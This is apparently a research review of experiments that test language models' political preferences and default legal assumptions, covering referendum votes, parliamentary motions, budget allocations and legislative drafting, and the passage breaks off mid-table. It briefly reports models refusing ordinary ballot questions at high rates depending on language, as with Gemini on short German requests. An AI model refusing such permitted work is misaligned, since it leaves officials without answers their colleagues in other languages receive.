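The no votes were not entirely mechanical, however. Barmettler's percentages imply that voters rejected 26 of the 48 proposals but accepted all three that Grok voted for and all eight that Mistral voted for. Eight proposals chosen at random would all be accepted ones less than once in a thousand attempts. Mistral's yes votes therefore reflected either something in the booklets or information about the results in its training data.

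### The same ballot in four languages

The table shows how often each model voted yes on the short version, how often it gave the same answer in every language, and how often its German vote matched the popular vote. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Yes, German | Yes, French | Yes, Italian | Yes, Romansh | Same answer in all languages | Matched the popular vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
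| GPT-5.4 | 48 | 48 | 46 | 46 | 98 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 46 | 50 | 48 | 94 | 96 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45 | 52 | 51 | 46 | 83 | 85 |
| Grok 4.20 | 6 | 17 | 10 | 13 | 83 | 60 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54 | 60 | 56 | 58 | 81 | 70 |
| Command A | 50 | 50 | 40 | 54 | 77 | 79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65 | 54 | 94 | 58 | 58 | 73 |
| Mistral Large | 17 | 19 | 38 | 82 | 50 | 71 |

GPT-5.4 changed its answer on only one proposal. Only Llama's and Mistral's yes rates differed between languages by more than chance would readily produce. Llama accepted nearly everything in Italian. Mistral rejected most proposals in German but accepted most of them in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. Its yes rate in Romansh is based on about 28 answers, because it refused the rest, and would fall to about 48% if every refusal counted as a no. Grok's consistency is less impressive than it looks because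 it almost always voted no, so its answers in two languages would usually match anyway.

French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss voters often differ, for example on welfare and relations with the European Union. The gaps between the models' French and German answers did not follow the gaps between French-speaking and German-speaking cantons, as would be expected if the models had learned to answer like the speakers of each language. With 48 votes, the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Still, uneven skill in the four languages seems a better explanation for Llama's and Mistral's swings than knowledge of Swiss regional politics.

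Refusals also depended on language and length. Gemini refused 98% of the short German requests and 54% of the short Romansh ones, but only 13% of the German requests that included the full booklet. Grok refused longer requests more often, rejecting 22–27% of those in German and 50–73% of those in French, but less than 9% elsewhere. Some of these may not have been refusals in the ordinary sense, because Barmettler also counted ambiguous and multi-paragraph replies, which would include a long explanation of both sides. Either way, in an office that works in several languages, officials using one language may get an answer while colleagues using another get none.

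### Memory, deference and eight models

GPT-5.4 matched the popular vote on 47 of 48 proposals. A model that always voted no would have matched 26. News coverage of most of these votes was probably in the training text, so GPT-5.4 may have been recalling results. Barmettler calls memorisation the most serious problem for this part of the study and checked for it by comparing votes held before and after a model's release. Agreement with the outcomes fell from 80% to 75% for Command A, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, and from 75% to 62.5% for Llama. Neither drop was statistically significant, but each model had only eight later votes, too few to detect anything but a very large drop. The check also does little to explain GPT-5.4's near-perfect score.

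Barmettler seems wrong to rule out memory as a cause of the shift to the centre on the grounds that knowing the result of a vote does not determine which party a model agrees with. A model that reproduced every result would agree with each party exactly as often as the voters did, and a centre party is usually on the winning side more often than a party at either end, so memory could make a model look centrist. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek matched far fewer results and shifted in the same direction. Llama and Mistral also gave different answers in different languages, which would be unlikely if they were relying on remembered results.

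The models may also have been deferring to the authorities. They agreed with the government's recommendation on 48–89% of votes. Barmettler dismisses deference because the centrist models agreed with The Centre at almost the same rate as with the government. DeepSeek, for example, agreed with the government on 89.1% of votes and with The Centre on 88.4%. But rates this similar are consistent with both deference and centrist leanings, so they can't be used to rule out deference.

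Barmettler says the short version contained no arguments, but the Swiss Federal Chancellery's design guide for the booklet, *Gestaltungskonzept Erläuterungen des Bundesrates*, describes a summary chapter with facts on the left-hand page and, on the right, each side's arguments and a chart of how parliament voted. If the models received both pages, their input included parliament's vote. The models gave the same answer at all three text lengths on 81–96% of proposals, although Grok's yes rate rose from 6% to 25% with the full booklet.

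Reducing four answers to two can in principle reverse the order of the parties, although Barmettler argues that it can only lower agreement. Suppose a model answers "rather yes" to ten questions. Party A answers "rather no" to six and "rather yes" to four, while Party B answers "yes" to six and "no" to four. On the four-point scale, the model agrees more with Party A, by 85 to 74. If only the direction counts, it agrees more with Party B, by 60% to 40%. The example suggests that the change of scale did not cause the Swiss result, because the four-point formula favours parties that give moderate answers. Dropping it should have lowered agreement with centre parties relative to the others, but the models' preference for The Centre grew.

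The shift to the centre is therefore real for these eight models on these 48 proposals, though its cause is uncertain. The evidence is much weaker for Barmettler's further claim that a model's Smartvote position does not predict the direction of its votes. The correlation was −0.25, but with only eight models, all with similar Smartvote positions, even a fairly strong relationship would have been hard to detect.

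### Motions in three European parliaments

A larger study of votes also found that models lean left. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, collected 15,765 motions and other items from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. They kept only the clauses that propose an action and removed the preamble, which is often written to persuade. The models then voted for or against each item, or could abstain on the Spanish ones. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with the far right. Two models built for Norwegian and Spanish did the same.

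Chen and colleagues also placed the models on a map of party positions, using political scientists' existing ratings of the parties on an economic scale and on a social scale running from liberal to traditional. They worked out how the parties' votes relate to these ratings, then applied the same formula to the models' votes. In the Dutch case, the models looked more moderate on the map than in the agreement figures. They scored about 5 to 6 on the social scale, while the progressive parties were at 1 to 2. A model whose votes are partly random would tend to land near the middle of the map, so the moderate position might reflect inconsistency more than moderate views.

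These models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 2. Most were small, and all were old by 2026. That might be why the result differs from Barmettler's, but the kind of proposal could matter just as much. A motion usually asks the government to do something. If left-wing parties support more motions, a model that tends to answer "for" will agree with the left, just as a model that answers "no" will disagree with parties that want change. Comparing each model with an imaginary legislator who supports every motion would show how much of the agreement comes from this tendency.

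The study's most useful finding for a parliament is that a model's support for a motion can change with the party named as its sponsor. Chen and colleagues repeated the votes, attributing the same motion to each party in turn. For each party, they took the share of motions a model supported with the party named and subtracted the share it supported with no party named. If a model backs 60 of 100 motions without a name and 48 when they are attributed to Party X, the result is −12 points. Right-wing parties received the largest and most consistent penalties, especially from GPT-4o mini. Naming other parties had smaller and less consistent effects, and Llama 2 often became more supportive whichever party was named. A committee that uses a model to summarise or compare amendments can easily avoid this problem by removing the sponsors' names first.

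### American floor votes

Aldahoul and colleagues compared models with members of the US Congress on 1,221 floor votes since January 2007. They left out committee and procedural votes, which are hard to explain in a short prompt. They told each model to pretend to be a member of the House of Representatives, gave it a description of the vote, and asked it to choose yea, nay or abstain. The prompt did not specify the member's party.

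To put models and legislators on one scale, Aldahoul and colleagues used W-NOMINATE, a standard method in political science, and treated the models' answers as votes by extra members of Congress. The method represents each vote as a choice between two points on a map, one for the bill passing and one for it failing, and assumes that legislators usually pick the point nearer to their own position. It then searches for the arrangement of legislators and points that best fits the recorded votes. Members who often vote together end up close together, and nobody has to decide beforehand which bills are left-wing.

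On the map's main axis, which separates the two parties almost perfectly, the models were spread across nearly the whole gap between Democrats and Republicans. All were to the left of the typical Republican. Three of the newer models, GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.5 35B and GLM 5 Turbo, were among the closest to the Republicans. Llama 3.2 1B was among the furthest left, but this very small model also changed its answers when Aldahoul and colleagues reordered the options, so its position means little. The researchers describe the models as liberal on a second axis, related to civil rights, but their account is hard to follow because it puts conservative views at the upper end and most models above the Republicans.

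Aldahoul and colleagues also measured how often each model switched sides. They scored a vote +1 if it matched the Republican majority and −1 if it matched the Democratic one, then calculated the variance of these scores. The variance is 0 for a model that always sides with one party and 1 for a model that divides its votes evenly. The median for models was 0.66. If p is the share of votes cast with one party, the variance is 4p(1 − p), so 0.66 corresponds to about 79% with one party and 21% with the other. That is more partisan than the paper's description of the result as essentially an even split. Members of Congress, scored on loyalty to their own party, had a median of 0.19, or about 95% loyalty. The models were therefore much less partisan than politicians, but the variance does not show which party they favoured.

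When Aldahoul and colleagues gave the same models 46 policy questions from a large survey of American voters, the results were quite different, with every model on the Democratic side. The team's explanation is that a survey question usually makes its political direction clear, while a bill's description often does not. A real member of Congress also knows what party leaders want and who wrote the bill.

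### Dividing a social budget

A model can vote yes on every bill, but when it divides a fixed budget, giving more to one purpose leaves less for others. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany. Each model did this six times per country, for 48 allocations in total. The prompt gave the size of the budget, described the country's main problems and listed 72 kinds of spending in 12 areas. The model had to give each kind a percentage and a short justification.

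The models gave pensions and older people an average of 15.3% of the budget in Spain and 14.1% in Germany. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán put the real share at 40–45%, based on OECD and Eurostat statistics. They conclude that the models reflect public debate, in which housing and jobs are prominent, better than they reflect government spending.

That comparison is unfair to the models because their 12 areas included education, justice, the environment and community life, which social spending statistics largely leave out. Only five areas match the reference, and the models put about 40% of the money into the other seven. To correct for this, the last two columns of the table count only the matching areas and use the midpoint of each reference range. All figures are percentages, with Spanish averages where the study separates the countries.

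| Area | Models' average | Reference | Models, matching areas only | Reference, matching areas only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 15.3 | 40–45 | 26 | 49 |
| Health | 18.6 | 25–30 | 31 | 32 |
| Family and children | 5.9 | 8–10 | 10 | 10 |
| Employment | 11.2 | 5–6 | 19 | 6 |
| Housing | 8.7 | 1–3 | 15 | 2 |

The apparent shortfalls in health and family spending disappear. Pensions still get only about half their real share, and the excess for housing and employment grows. The corrected figures are still rough because the reference has a separate share for disability, which the models' list lacked.

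Two features of the prompt could have produced some of what remains. It mentioned a housing crisis in Spain and housing shortages in Germany, so a model that spent heavily on housing may have been responding to the brief. But it also mentioned ageing in both countries, and the models still allocated little to pensions. The number of budget lines in each area may also have mattered. Pensions had five of the 72 lines and housing had seven, so an equal split across lines would give pensions 7% and housing 10%. GPT-4o, which spread its money more evenly than the others, gave pensions 7.9% in Spain. Asking the models to divide the budget between the 12 areas first, and then within each area, would show whether the list of lines had affected their allocations.

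The differences between models were large. Claude gave Spanish pensions 25.6%, more than three times GPT-4o's share, and its six runs all fell between 24% and 26%. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán report very strong statistical evidence for such differences, but they seem to have overstated it. To compare two models, they checked each run of one against each run of the other and counted how often the first model's figure was higher. Six runs per model make 36 comparisons, so the count cannot exceed 36, yet they report counts of 555 and 628. They probably treated the separate lines within an area as independent observations. Claude's lead over GPT-4o on pensions is clear without a test, but the claim that the models differ in nearly every area is less secure.

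Only Claude changed its budget much between countries. Its pension share fell from 25.6% in Spain to 19.7% in Germany, while health rose from 22.4% to 25.7% and became the largest item. Its pension share for Germany ranged from 15% to 26% across runs, so an official who asked once could have received a figure close to Spain's. Grok raised migration spending from 3.4% to 4.8% for Germany, whose prompt mentioned more than two million refugees. GPT-4o and DeepSeek each gave the two countries nearly the same budget. All four models dated from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-4o was about two years old at the time of the experiment in April 2026, so newer models may adapt better.

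A real budget is also an odd standard for judging a preference. Pension spending is high because past laws committed the money, and a finance minister cannot reassign it in a year. A model starting from scratch might reasonably choose something else. The danger for a ministry is that the model presents its figures as a plan for an existing country without mentioning the commitments the plan would break.

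### Whether questionnaires predict these choices

Models vote in the same general direction as their questionnaire answers in some cases. Chen and colleagues found agreement with the left across thousands of motions, and all the models Aldahoul and colleagues tested voted to the left of the typical Republican. Barmettler's referendums are the clearest exception. His models were newer and his proposals came with more explanation, so both are closer to what a ministry would use today, but eight models in one country are not enough to outweigh the other findings.

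Questionnaires do much worse at predicting which model will vote further left. GLM 5 Turbo, for example, was among the most Republican-leaning models on American floor votes but among the most liberal on the voter survey, where it was to the left of the average strong Democrat. An office that chose between models by their survey scores could easily pick the wrong one for its purposes.

A model's position on a left-right scale is even less useful for predicting how it will divide a budget. Pensions and housing are both welfare spending, so a left-wing score does not show how a model would split money between them. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán point out that a left-leaning model might be expected to protect pensions, but theirs did the opposite.

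A ministry would learn more by testing a candidate model on the ministry's own recent bills, including some decided after the model's release, and wording some questions so that yes means keeping the present law. This would still test only part of the work, because the model would be voting on proposals that somebody else had already written.

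## Experiments in drafting and assessing legislation

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) says drafting may be the policymaking task that language models do best, citing their fluent first drafts. But a ministry can't judge from a draft's fluency which policies it contains. To find out which policies a model tends to include, a researcher could give it a brief that leaves some policy choices open, run it many times and count the options in the resulting bills. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. *DOCKET* (2026), a new benchmark, covers a related task, AI-assisted policy feedback in US rulemaking. Other studies have models explain, read, score or plan legislation, and mostly measure the quality of the output or the model's knowledge. The best evidence on models' preferences comes from asking them for essays and blog posts.

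### Predicting the official reasons for a bill

Romanian bills come with an *expunere de motive*, an official memorandum giving the reasons for the change. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) used these memoranda as the standard for judging memoranda written by language models. They took 15 law proposals, on subjects including labour law and criminal law, and gave six models a structured description of each change. They prompted each model to act as a Romanian legislative expert and write the most likely memorandum, with legal, social, economic and administrative reasons. Each model wrote five memoranda per proposal, making 450 in total.

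A model judge, a language model that scores another model's output, then compared each text with the real memorandum and rated it from 1 to 5 on closeness, coverage and factual alignment. Closeness is overall similarity, coverage is how many of the official arguments appear, and factual alignment is how well the statistics, legal references and names of institutions match.

| Model | Closeness | Coverage | Factual alignment |
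|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.64 | 4.45 | 4.09 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.63 | 4.37 | 4.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.63 | 4.64 | 4.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 | 4.03 | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.75 |

The three Llama models, whose weights are open, score clearly lower, but text length may explain some of the gap. The top three models wrote 5,500 to 8,600 characters per text, while the Llama models wrote about 3,000. Longer texts tended to get higher closeness scores (a correlation of 0.56). The judge used only the top half of its scale, never scoring below 3. The 450 texts cover just 15 bills, but the significance tests count five runs on the same bill as five separate pieces of evidence.

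Some bills were harder than others for all the models. Closeness averaged 4.53 for the easiest ones, which implemented EU directives or amended procedures, and 3.93 for a proposal to earmark money for a particular religious institution. Lucau and Voicu conclude that models reproduce familiar templates well but invent plausible reasons when a bill comes out of unusual domestic politics. That is believable, but they don't report how many reasons the models invented, and 3.93 is not a low score. They are more specific about Claude Haiku, which made up article numbers, got dates wrong and referred to institutions incorrectly, all within well-organised arguments where a busy legislator could easily miss the errors.

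### Ignorance or ideology

Lucau and Voicu also argue that the main risk to legislators is a model's ignorance of context rather than a stable ideological bias. Their experiment cannot support that comparison because they asked for the most likely official rationale. An opposition researcher can describe the government's reasons accurately while disagreeing with all of them, and a model with strong leanings could do the same. None of the scores measured whether a text leaned left or right. The study measures knowledge of Romanian lawmaking and the quality of the imitation, but provides almost no evidence about policy preference.

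A model can also lack information and lean towards a policy at the same time. Without the real reason for a bill, it has to supply one, and that reason may favour a policy. For the religious institution, it might cite protecting heritage, providing social services or supporting religious freedom. If it nearly always gave the same reason for bills of this kind, that would be a repeatable tendency that appears only when the real explanation is missing. Lucau and Voicu could test for this in their existing texts by coding the reasons that don't appear in the official memoranda.

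Factual errors can be hard to tell apart from policy leanings. *POLIS-Bench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about Chinese and English government policies. When one policy mentioned compliance requirements without explaining them in detail, two small models, Qwen3-8B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, invented a data privacy requirement. This is a factual error, but a model that regularly filled gaps with privacy duties would also have a policy leaning. A single example cannot show whether these models do this regularly.

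### Understanding policy in two languages

POLIS-Bench measures comprehension of policy texts. Models must find and interpret a clause, propose a solution to a concrete problem, or judge whether something complies with a policy. A model judge marks each answer right or wrong against a reference answer taken from the policy text.

Eight of the 11 models were more accurate on English policies than on Chinese ones. GPT-4.1 scored 75% in English and 62% in Chinese. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in English and 79% in Chinese, the highest Chinese score of any model. Two other models from Chinese developers, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3, did worse in Chinese than in English. However, the English and Chinese questions came from different policies, so the Chinese texts may have been harder. A paired-prompt test would have used the same policy in both languages.

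The task of proposing a solution seems similar to drafting, but its scoring doesn't allow for different policy preferences. An answer passes only if its main idea matches the existing policy and it adds nothing that the reference doesn't cover. A model therefore fails whether it proposes a different lawful solution or misunderstands the problem.

Yang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on 2,500 questions from the same collection, which raised its accuracy from just over 50% to about 95%. This is encouraging for a ministry that wants a small model to apply its current policies. The same training might also make the model favour those policies when a brief leaves the choice open, but the study did not test this.

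### Scoring AI laws by theme

Officials may also ask a model what a bill emphasises. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores AI policies from 0 to 100 on five themes: antitrust, industrial policy, national security, civil and human rights, and safety and security. A high score means the text deals heavily with the theme, whether it promotes, restricts or exempts the activity concerned. A law exempting AI companies from antitrust rules could therefore get a high antitrust score.

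What Carvão and colleagues call their calibrated model does not write answers. It uses an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The tool splits a law into overlapping passages of 200 words and compares each one with written definitions of 31 items, such as incident reporting. It keeps the best match for each item and takes a weighted average for each theme. For SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, the safety score is:

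0.25 × 55.70 (testing) + 0.15 × (62.73 + 53.92 + 52.60) (incident reporting, cybersecurity and human oversight) + 0.10 × (58.28 + 47.67 + 53.76) (whistleblowers, audits and personal safety) = 55.28

Carvão and colleagues then gave the items to six commercial models, using the kind of prompt a policy analyst might write. The table compares the results for SB 53 and the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition among large online platforms.

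| Theme | Digital Markets Act: calibrated | Digital Markets Act: six models | SB 53: calibrated | SB 53: six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | 50.3 | 77.5–100 | 48.4 | 0–16.3 |
| Industrial policy | 39.2 | 0–4.2 | 49.3 | 6.3–23.8 |
| National security | 42.8 | 0–11.3 | 50.9 | 0–12.5 |
| Civil and human rights | 46.0 | 29.0–60.3 | 52.1 | 10.0–21.3 |
| Safety and security | 44.4 | 0–28.3 | 55.3 | 50.0–78.8 |

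The commercial models gave most of their points to each law's main theme. Carvão and colleagues take this to mean that the models miss secondary provisions, though they do not claim that their own tool is better. The calibrated scores seem a poor standard, because SB 53 scores almost as high on antitrust as the Digital Markets Act and higher than the Sherman Act, the founding statute of American antitrust law, which scores only 41. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that embedding scores tend to bunch in the middle.

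The weights also explain some of the commercial models' low scores. SB 53 includes plans for a public computing cluster, which is industrial policy, but computing infrastructure makes up only 15% of that theme's score. A law with full marks on that item and none on the others would score 15, well within the commercial models' range.

A model's distance from the calibrated scores is therefore weak evidence of error and no evidence of a policy leaning, because the exercise measures how models interpret a law rather than what they would recommend putting in it. The differences between the commercial models could still matter to a ministry studying foreign legislation. GPT-5.2 gave the Digital Markets Act 29 for civil and human rights, while Grok 4.1 gave it 60, so two officials using different models could give their minister quite different descriptions of the same law.

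### The FoRGED Act trial

Richard Beutel and Art Nicewick of George Mason University's Baroni Center (2025) used ChatGPT and Grok to analyse the FoRGED Act, a US Senate bill to overhaul defence procurement. In their white paper, they say they trained the models, but the process they describe is prompting. They used a spreadsheet to generate ten questions about each of the bill's 283 repeals and four about each of 30 recommendations, 2,950 prompts in total. A panel of procurement specialists, including staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee, commented informally on the quality of the results, but the results were not scored or compared with the work of human analysts.

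The panel liked many of the summaries but complained that the models sounded authoritative when they lacked the information to answer. The analysis also wrongly described one part of the bill as increasing scrutiny of mergers. One panellist objected to the use of press releases, which are usually one-sided when they concern American bills. That objection is about bias in the retrieved documents, not the models' own leanings.

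The trial came closest to testing preference when the analysis suggested sunset clauses, which make a provision expire on a set date. Whether a law should expire is a choice point, and a model that kept proposing sunset clauses without being asked would have a leaning. But the white paper credits the idea to the AI and, in the same sentence, calls it part of the explicit training, so it is unclear whether the models came up with it unprompted.

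Beutel and Nicewick also worry that staff who rely on AI will prefer small adjustments to bold reforms, because the models are good at refining existing text. They offer no data on this. The effect would resemble the status quo preference that may explain some of the Swiss referendum votes, but it would come from how people use the tool.

### Listing the choices in a bill

Roy Lee, who drafts legislation in Guernsey, tested whether models can identify the policy questions that officials must settle before drafting starts. Lee described the work in *Crafting by Prompt*, an article in the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel's *The Loophole* (2025). There were two trials, one on a law to set up citizens' assemblies on climate policy and one on a goods and services tax. In each trial, Lee asked every model for the questions, then asked whether there were any more. Lee combined the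 models' answers into a master list of 71 topics per trial that might need a provision, and counted how many each model had found.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the most topics in both trials, with 42 for the assemblies and 52 for the tax. The lowest counts were 25 for Grok 2 on the assemblies and 17 for Perplexity on the tax. Even the best model missed 41% of the topics for the assemblies and 27% for the tax. The true gaps may be larger, because the master list would omit any topic that every model overlooked. Lee recommends combining several models. The method took about two days, compared with roughly six weeks for a similar checklist Lee once compiled by reading papers and foreign laws.

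The trials measured knowledge, and one experienced drafter judged the results. The models dated from 2024, and current ones would probably find more. Lee did not check the lists against conventional research, so it is clearer how much time the models saved than how complete the lists were.

A list of questions can still influence policy through the options it suggests. Lee's notes on how to choose members of a citizens' assembly record only random selection for Perplexity, and random selection or stratified sampling for Claude. For Mistral's Le Chat, they also include election and appointment. An official who consulted only Perplexity or Claude might not realise that members could be elected. Brief notes on one conversation with each model are too little evidence to establish a leaning. A simple way to look for one would be to repeat the request and count the options, and Lee's checklists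 contain dozens of choices to ask about.

### Default positions in open writing

The strongest evidence that models take sides in their writing comes from outside legislation. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) studied how models write about political issues when the request doesn't say which side to take. They drew 212 issues and 3,916 request templates, such as "write a blog about", from real conversations with chatbots. For each issue, they tested eight models with 1,000 of the templates and collected five answers to each prompt, or about 5,000 texts per model. One of the eight, Llama 3.1 70B, then classified every text, including its own, as wholly in favour, mostly in favour, neutral, mostly against, wholly against, or a refusal.

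A model has a default stance on an issue if at least half of its texts on that issue fall into the same category. GPT-4o mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues. It was neutral on 69 of these, in favour on 67 and against on 44. Some one-sidedness is welcome, because 25 of the issues concern crime or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy. But GPT-4o mini took a side on 111 issues, so at least 86 of those were on other subjects.

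The eight models came from American and Chinese developers and had very similar defaults. On a subset of 20 issues, all of them were closer to the opinions of Democratic voters than to those of Republican voters. If drafting showed the same pattern, a ministry that disliked one model's leanings would gain little by switching to another. Models could argue the opposite side of most issues when told to, but a strong default was harder to overcome. It might also be harder to get a model to draft a bill that runs against its usual position, though nobody seems to have tested this.

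Röttger and colleagues measure preference, and using many templates makes their results much firmer than a single quiz answer. However, they tested only English prompts, and the models date from 2024. A more basic limit is that an issue is much broader than a choice point. For example, a model could write favourably about data protection in every essay and still draft a law that lets the minister appoint the regulator.

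### A law from a one-sentence brief

*The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026) is a philosophical paper about whether a text can be law if no author intended it. In February 2024, Rabanos and Spaić asked GPT-4 to act as a legislator and draft a statute prohibiting people from carrying guns in public places. They use the draft to show that a model can produce text that looks like law, and criticise it as too generic. They do not analyse its policy, but the draft settles several matters that their instructions left open.

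| Matter left open | What the draft provides |
|---|---|
| What counts as a firearm | Any device that fires a projectile by explosive, compressed gas or "any other mechanism", which includes air rifles and arguably bows |
| Who may still carry one | Police and soldiers on duty, licensed security guards at work, and anyone with a written exemption |
| Reasons for an exemption | Hunting, sport shooting and other activities considered safe, with no mention of self-defence |
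| Punishment | A fine, imprisonment or both, with no maximum |
| Who grants exemptions | A blank for the user to fill in |

One draft from an old model cannot establish a leaning. But the table shows that a draft's choices are easy to record, so a researcher could record them for a hundred drafts from the same brief. If 90 of them exempted private security guards, but only a third of the state's own weapons laws did, the model would have a policy leaning relative to those laws. The researcher would also need to count blanks, because a model that leaves the licensing authority blank lets the official choose it, instead of filling in an authority such as "the Minister of the Interior".

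None of the other designs captures this kind of detail. Essays and votes show a general position, and a predicted rationale explains a rule that somebody else chose. Coding a draft clause by clause could also miss how its parts work together, for example if an independent commission appoints the regulator but the minister controls the budget. Omissions are the easiest choices to overlook. GPT-4's gun law, for instance, gives people no right to appeal when the authority refuses them an exemption.

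## Which country's law a model assumes, and how the prompt language changes it

A jurisdictional default is the country whose law and institutions a model assumes when the prompt names none. Instructions for drafting a whole bill will normally name the country, but a quick question, such as how regulators are usually appointed, may well leave it out.

One possible error is that the model states the wrong country's law as fact. Suppose an official in a small state outside the EU asks how soon a company must report a data leak, and the model replies that the legal limit is 72 hours, which is the EU's rule. The official can catch this error by checking the statute book.

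If an official asks for a draft clause and the model writes 72 hours because that is "standard", it makes the mistake of presenting a foreign rule as the normal one. The official can't catch this by looking for false statements, because the clause contains none, or by checking existing statutes, because the law is new.

A model might also propose 72 hours when an official writes in English and two weeks when the official writes in the national language, even if both prompts name the state. The model is then recommending a different policy in each language, and somebody who works in only one of them would not notice.

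### Sixty questions with no country

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, directly tested which country's law models assume. They wrote 60 short prompts, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Personal data protection rules", and removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies. A bilingual researcher produced matching versions in English and Chinese. They tested four American models (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three Chinese models (DeepSeek-Chat and two small Qwen models).

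Each model received every prompt in both languages under three conditions: no added system prompt, a system prompt with instructions to be a helpful assistant and answer directly and concisely, and a system prompt with instructions to give only the single best response. This produced 60 × 7 × 2 × 3 = 2,520 responses.

A bilingual annotator labelled every response by hand without knowing which model had written it. A response counted as US, China or Other if it relied on one country's rules, either by naming the country or by mentioning an institution such as the IRS, the American tax agency. It counted as Multiple if it named several countries without choosing one, as Generic if it described only general principles, and as None if the model refused or went off topic. For example, an answer that described American tax brackets would be US, one that described both American and Chinese brackets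 would be Multiple, and one that said "most countries tax higher incomes at higher rates" would be Generic.

To check the labels, a second person relabelled 150 responses and agreed on 125 of them, or 83.3%. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, so Wang and Suresh also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, was 0.78. One label in six was disputed, but this matters little because the differences between languages are very large. The table combines the results for all seven models, in per cent.

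| System prompt | Prompt language | US | China | Other | Multiple | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | English | 24 | 4 | 1 | 46 | 25 |
| None added | Chinese | 1 | 51 | 0 | 12 | 35 |
| Helpful assistant | English | 25 | 1 | 1 | 28 | 45 |
| Helpful assistant | Chinese | 1 | 45 | 0 | 10 | 44 |
| Single answer | English | 75 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| Single answer | Chinese | 2 | 53 | 1 | 0 | 43 |

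When the models had to give one answer, 74.5% of the English responses used US law and 53.3% of the Chinese responses used Chinese law. The Chinese figure is lower because many of the Chinese responses were still general. Among responses that used one country's law, 82% of the English ones used US law and 94% of the Chinese ones used Chinese law.

The single-answer instruction tripled the use of US law in English but barely changed the use of Chinese law in Chinese. So in English, ordinary use mostly hides the models' default to US law, because they tend to compare countries unless they have to give a single answer. Drafting also requires a single answer, since a clause has to contain one rule.

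All seven models used Chinese law more often when prompted in Chinese and US law more often when prompted in English, under all three conditions. The size of the effect is much less certain. With the single-answer instruction, the American models used Chinese law 58 percentage points more often in Chinese than in English, but the 95% interval runs from 20 to 85 points. Across the three conditions, GPT-5.4 used US law in 25% of its English responses, while Gemini used it in 54%.

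### Why language may not be the only cause

The two sets of prompts differ in more than language. A translated phrase can have associations that the original lacks, and Wang and Suresh acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of these from that of the language itself. The script or spelling could also have pointed the models towards a particular country. The Chinese prompts used simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and the English prompts used the American spelling "labor". Repeating the test with traditional characters and British spelling would show how much these cues contribute. The result would interest a ministry in Wellington, since New Zealand uses the spelling "labour".

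Companies that offer models over the internet may also add hidden instructions or adjust answers for local markets, and Wang and Suresh could not see or control such settings. But these settings cannot explain the whole pattern, because they ran three of the models on their own machines and found a pattern in the same direction.

Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask for the user's location or say at the start which country its answer covers. A government can more easily name the country in the system prompt. None of the audit's three conditions did this, so the audit does not show how well it would work.

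### American answers in other languages

Another test seems at first to contradict the audit. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models in 12 languages on 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as when the tax year ends. It measured American bias as the share of replies that included the American answer, minus the share expected because some countries have the same answer as the United States. The legal drinking age, for example, is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States. In languages other than English, about 50% of replies included the American answer, compared with an expected 26%. The difference ranged from roughly zero for Falcon 3 to 42 percentage points for Grok 4.

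Wang and Suresh found almost no reliance on US law in Chinese. Their result probably differs from that of Mor-Lan and colleagues because Mor-Lan's team counted an American answer anywhere in the reply, while Wang and Suresh labelled the main country. In 17.5% of replies, the model gave the right local answer and added an unrequested American one. The American answer replaced the local one in only 6.5%. A model can therefore give the right country's law and still present US law as the natural comparison, which is close to presenting a foreign rule as normal.

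Post-trained models showed more American bias than their base versions. This suggests the bias does not come only from the amount of American text on the internet.

The models also favoured some countries over others that share the same language. In English, they gave too much weight to the United States and too little to South Africa, New Zealand and Australia. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Congo and Mali. Writing prompts in the national language may therefore do little to help a small country that shares its language with a larger one.

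### American institutions in answers to real questions

Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *WILDSEEK*, looked for the same habit in answers to 3,077 English questions that people had asked chatbots. A model judge first checked whether the question pointed to a country, for example by mentioning Medicare or Britain's NHS. If it did not, the judge looked for signs that the answer assumed the United States, such as presenting American regulators as the main authorities, dollar amounts as universal, or American employment law as general law. An answer with such signs failed unless it clearly said that the information was American or told the user to check local rules. For example, one failing answer listed American federal agencies when the user had asked whether government agencies hire trainee property valuers.

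| Model | Failures without web search (%) | Failures with web search (%) |
|---|---|---|
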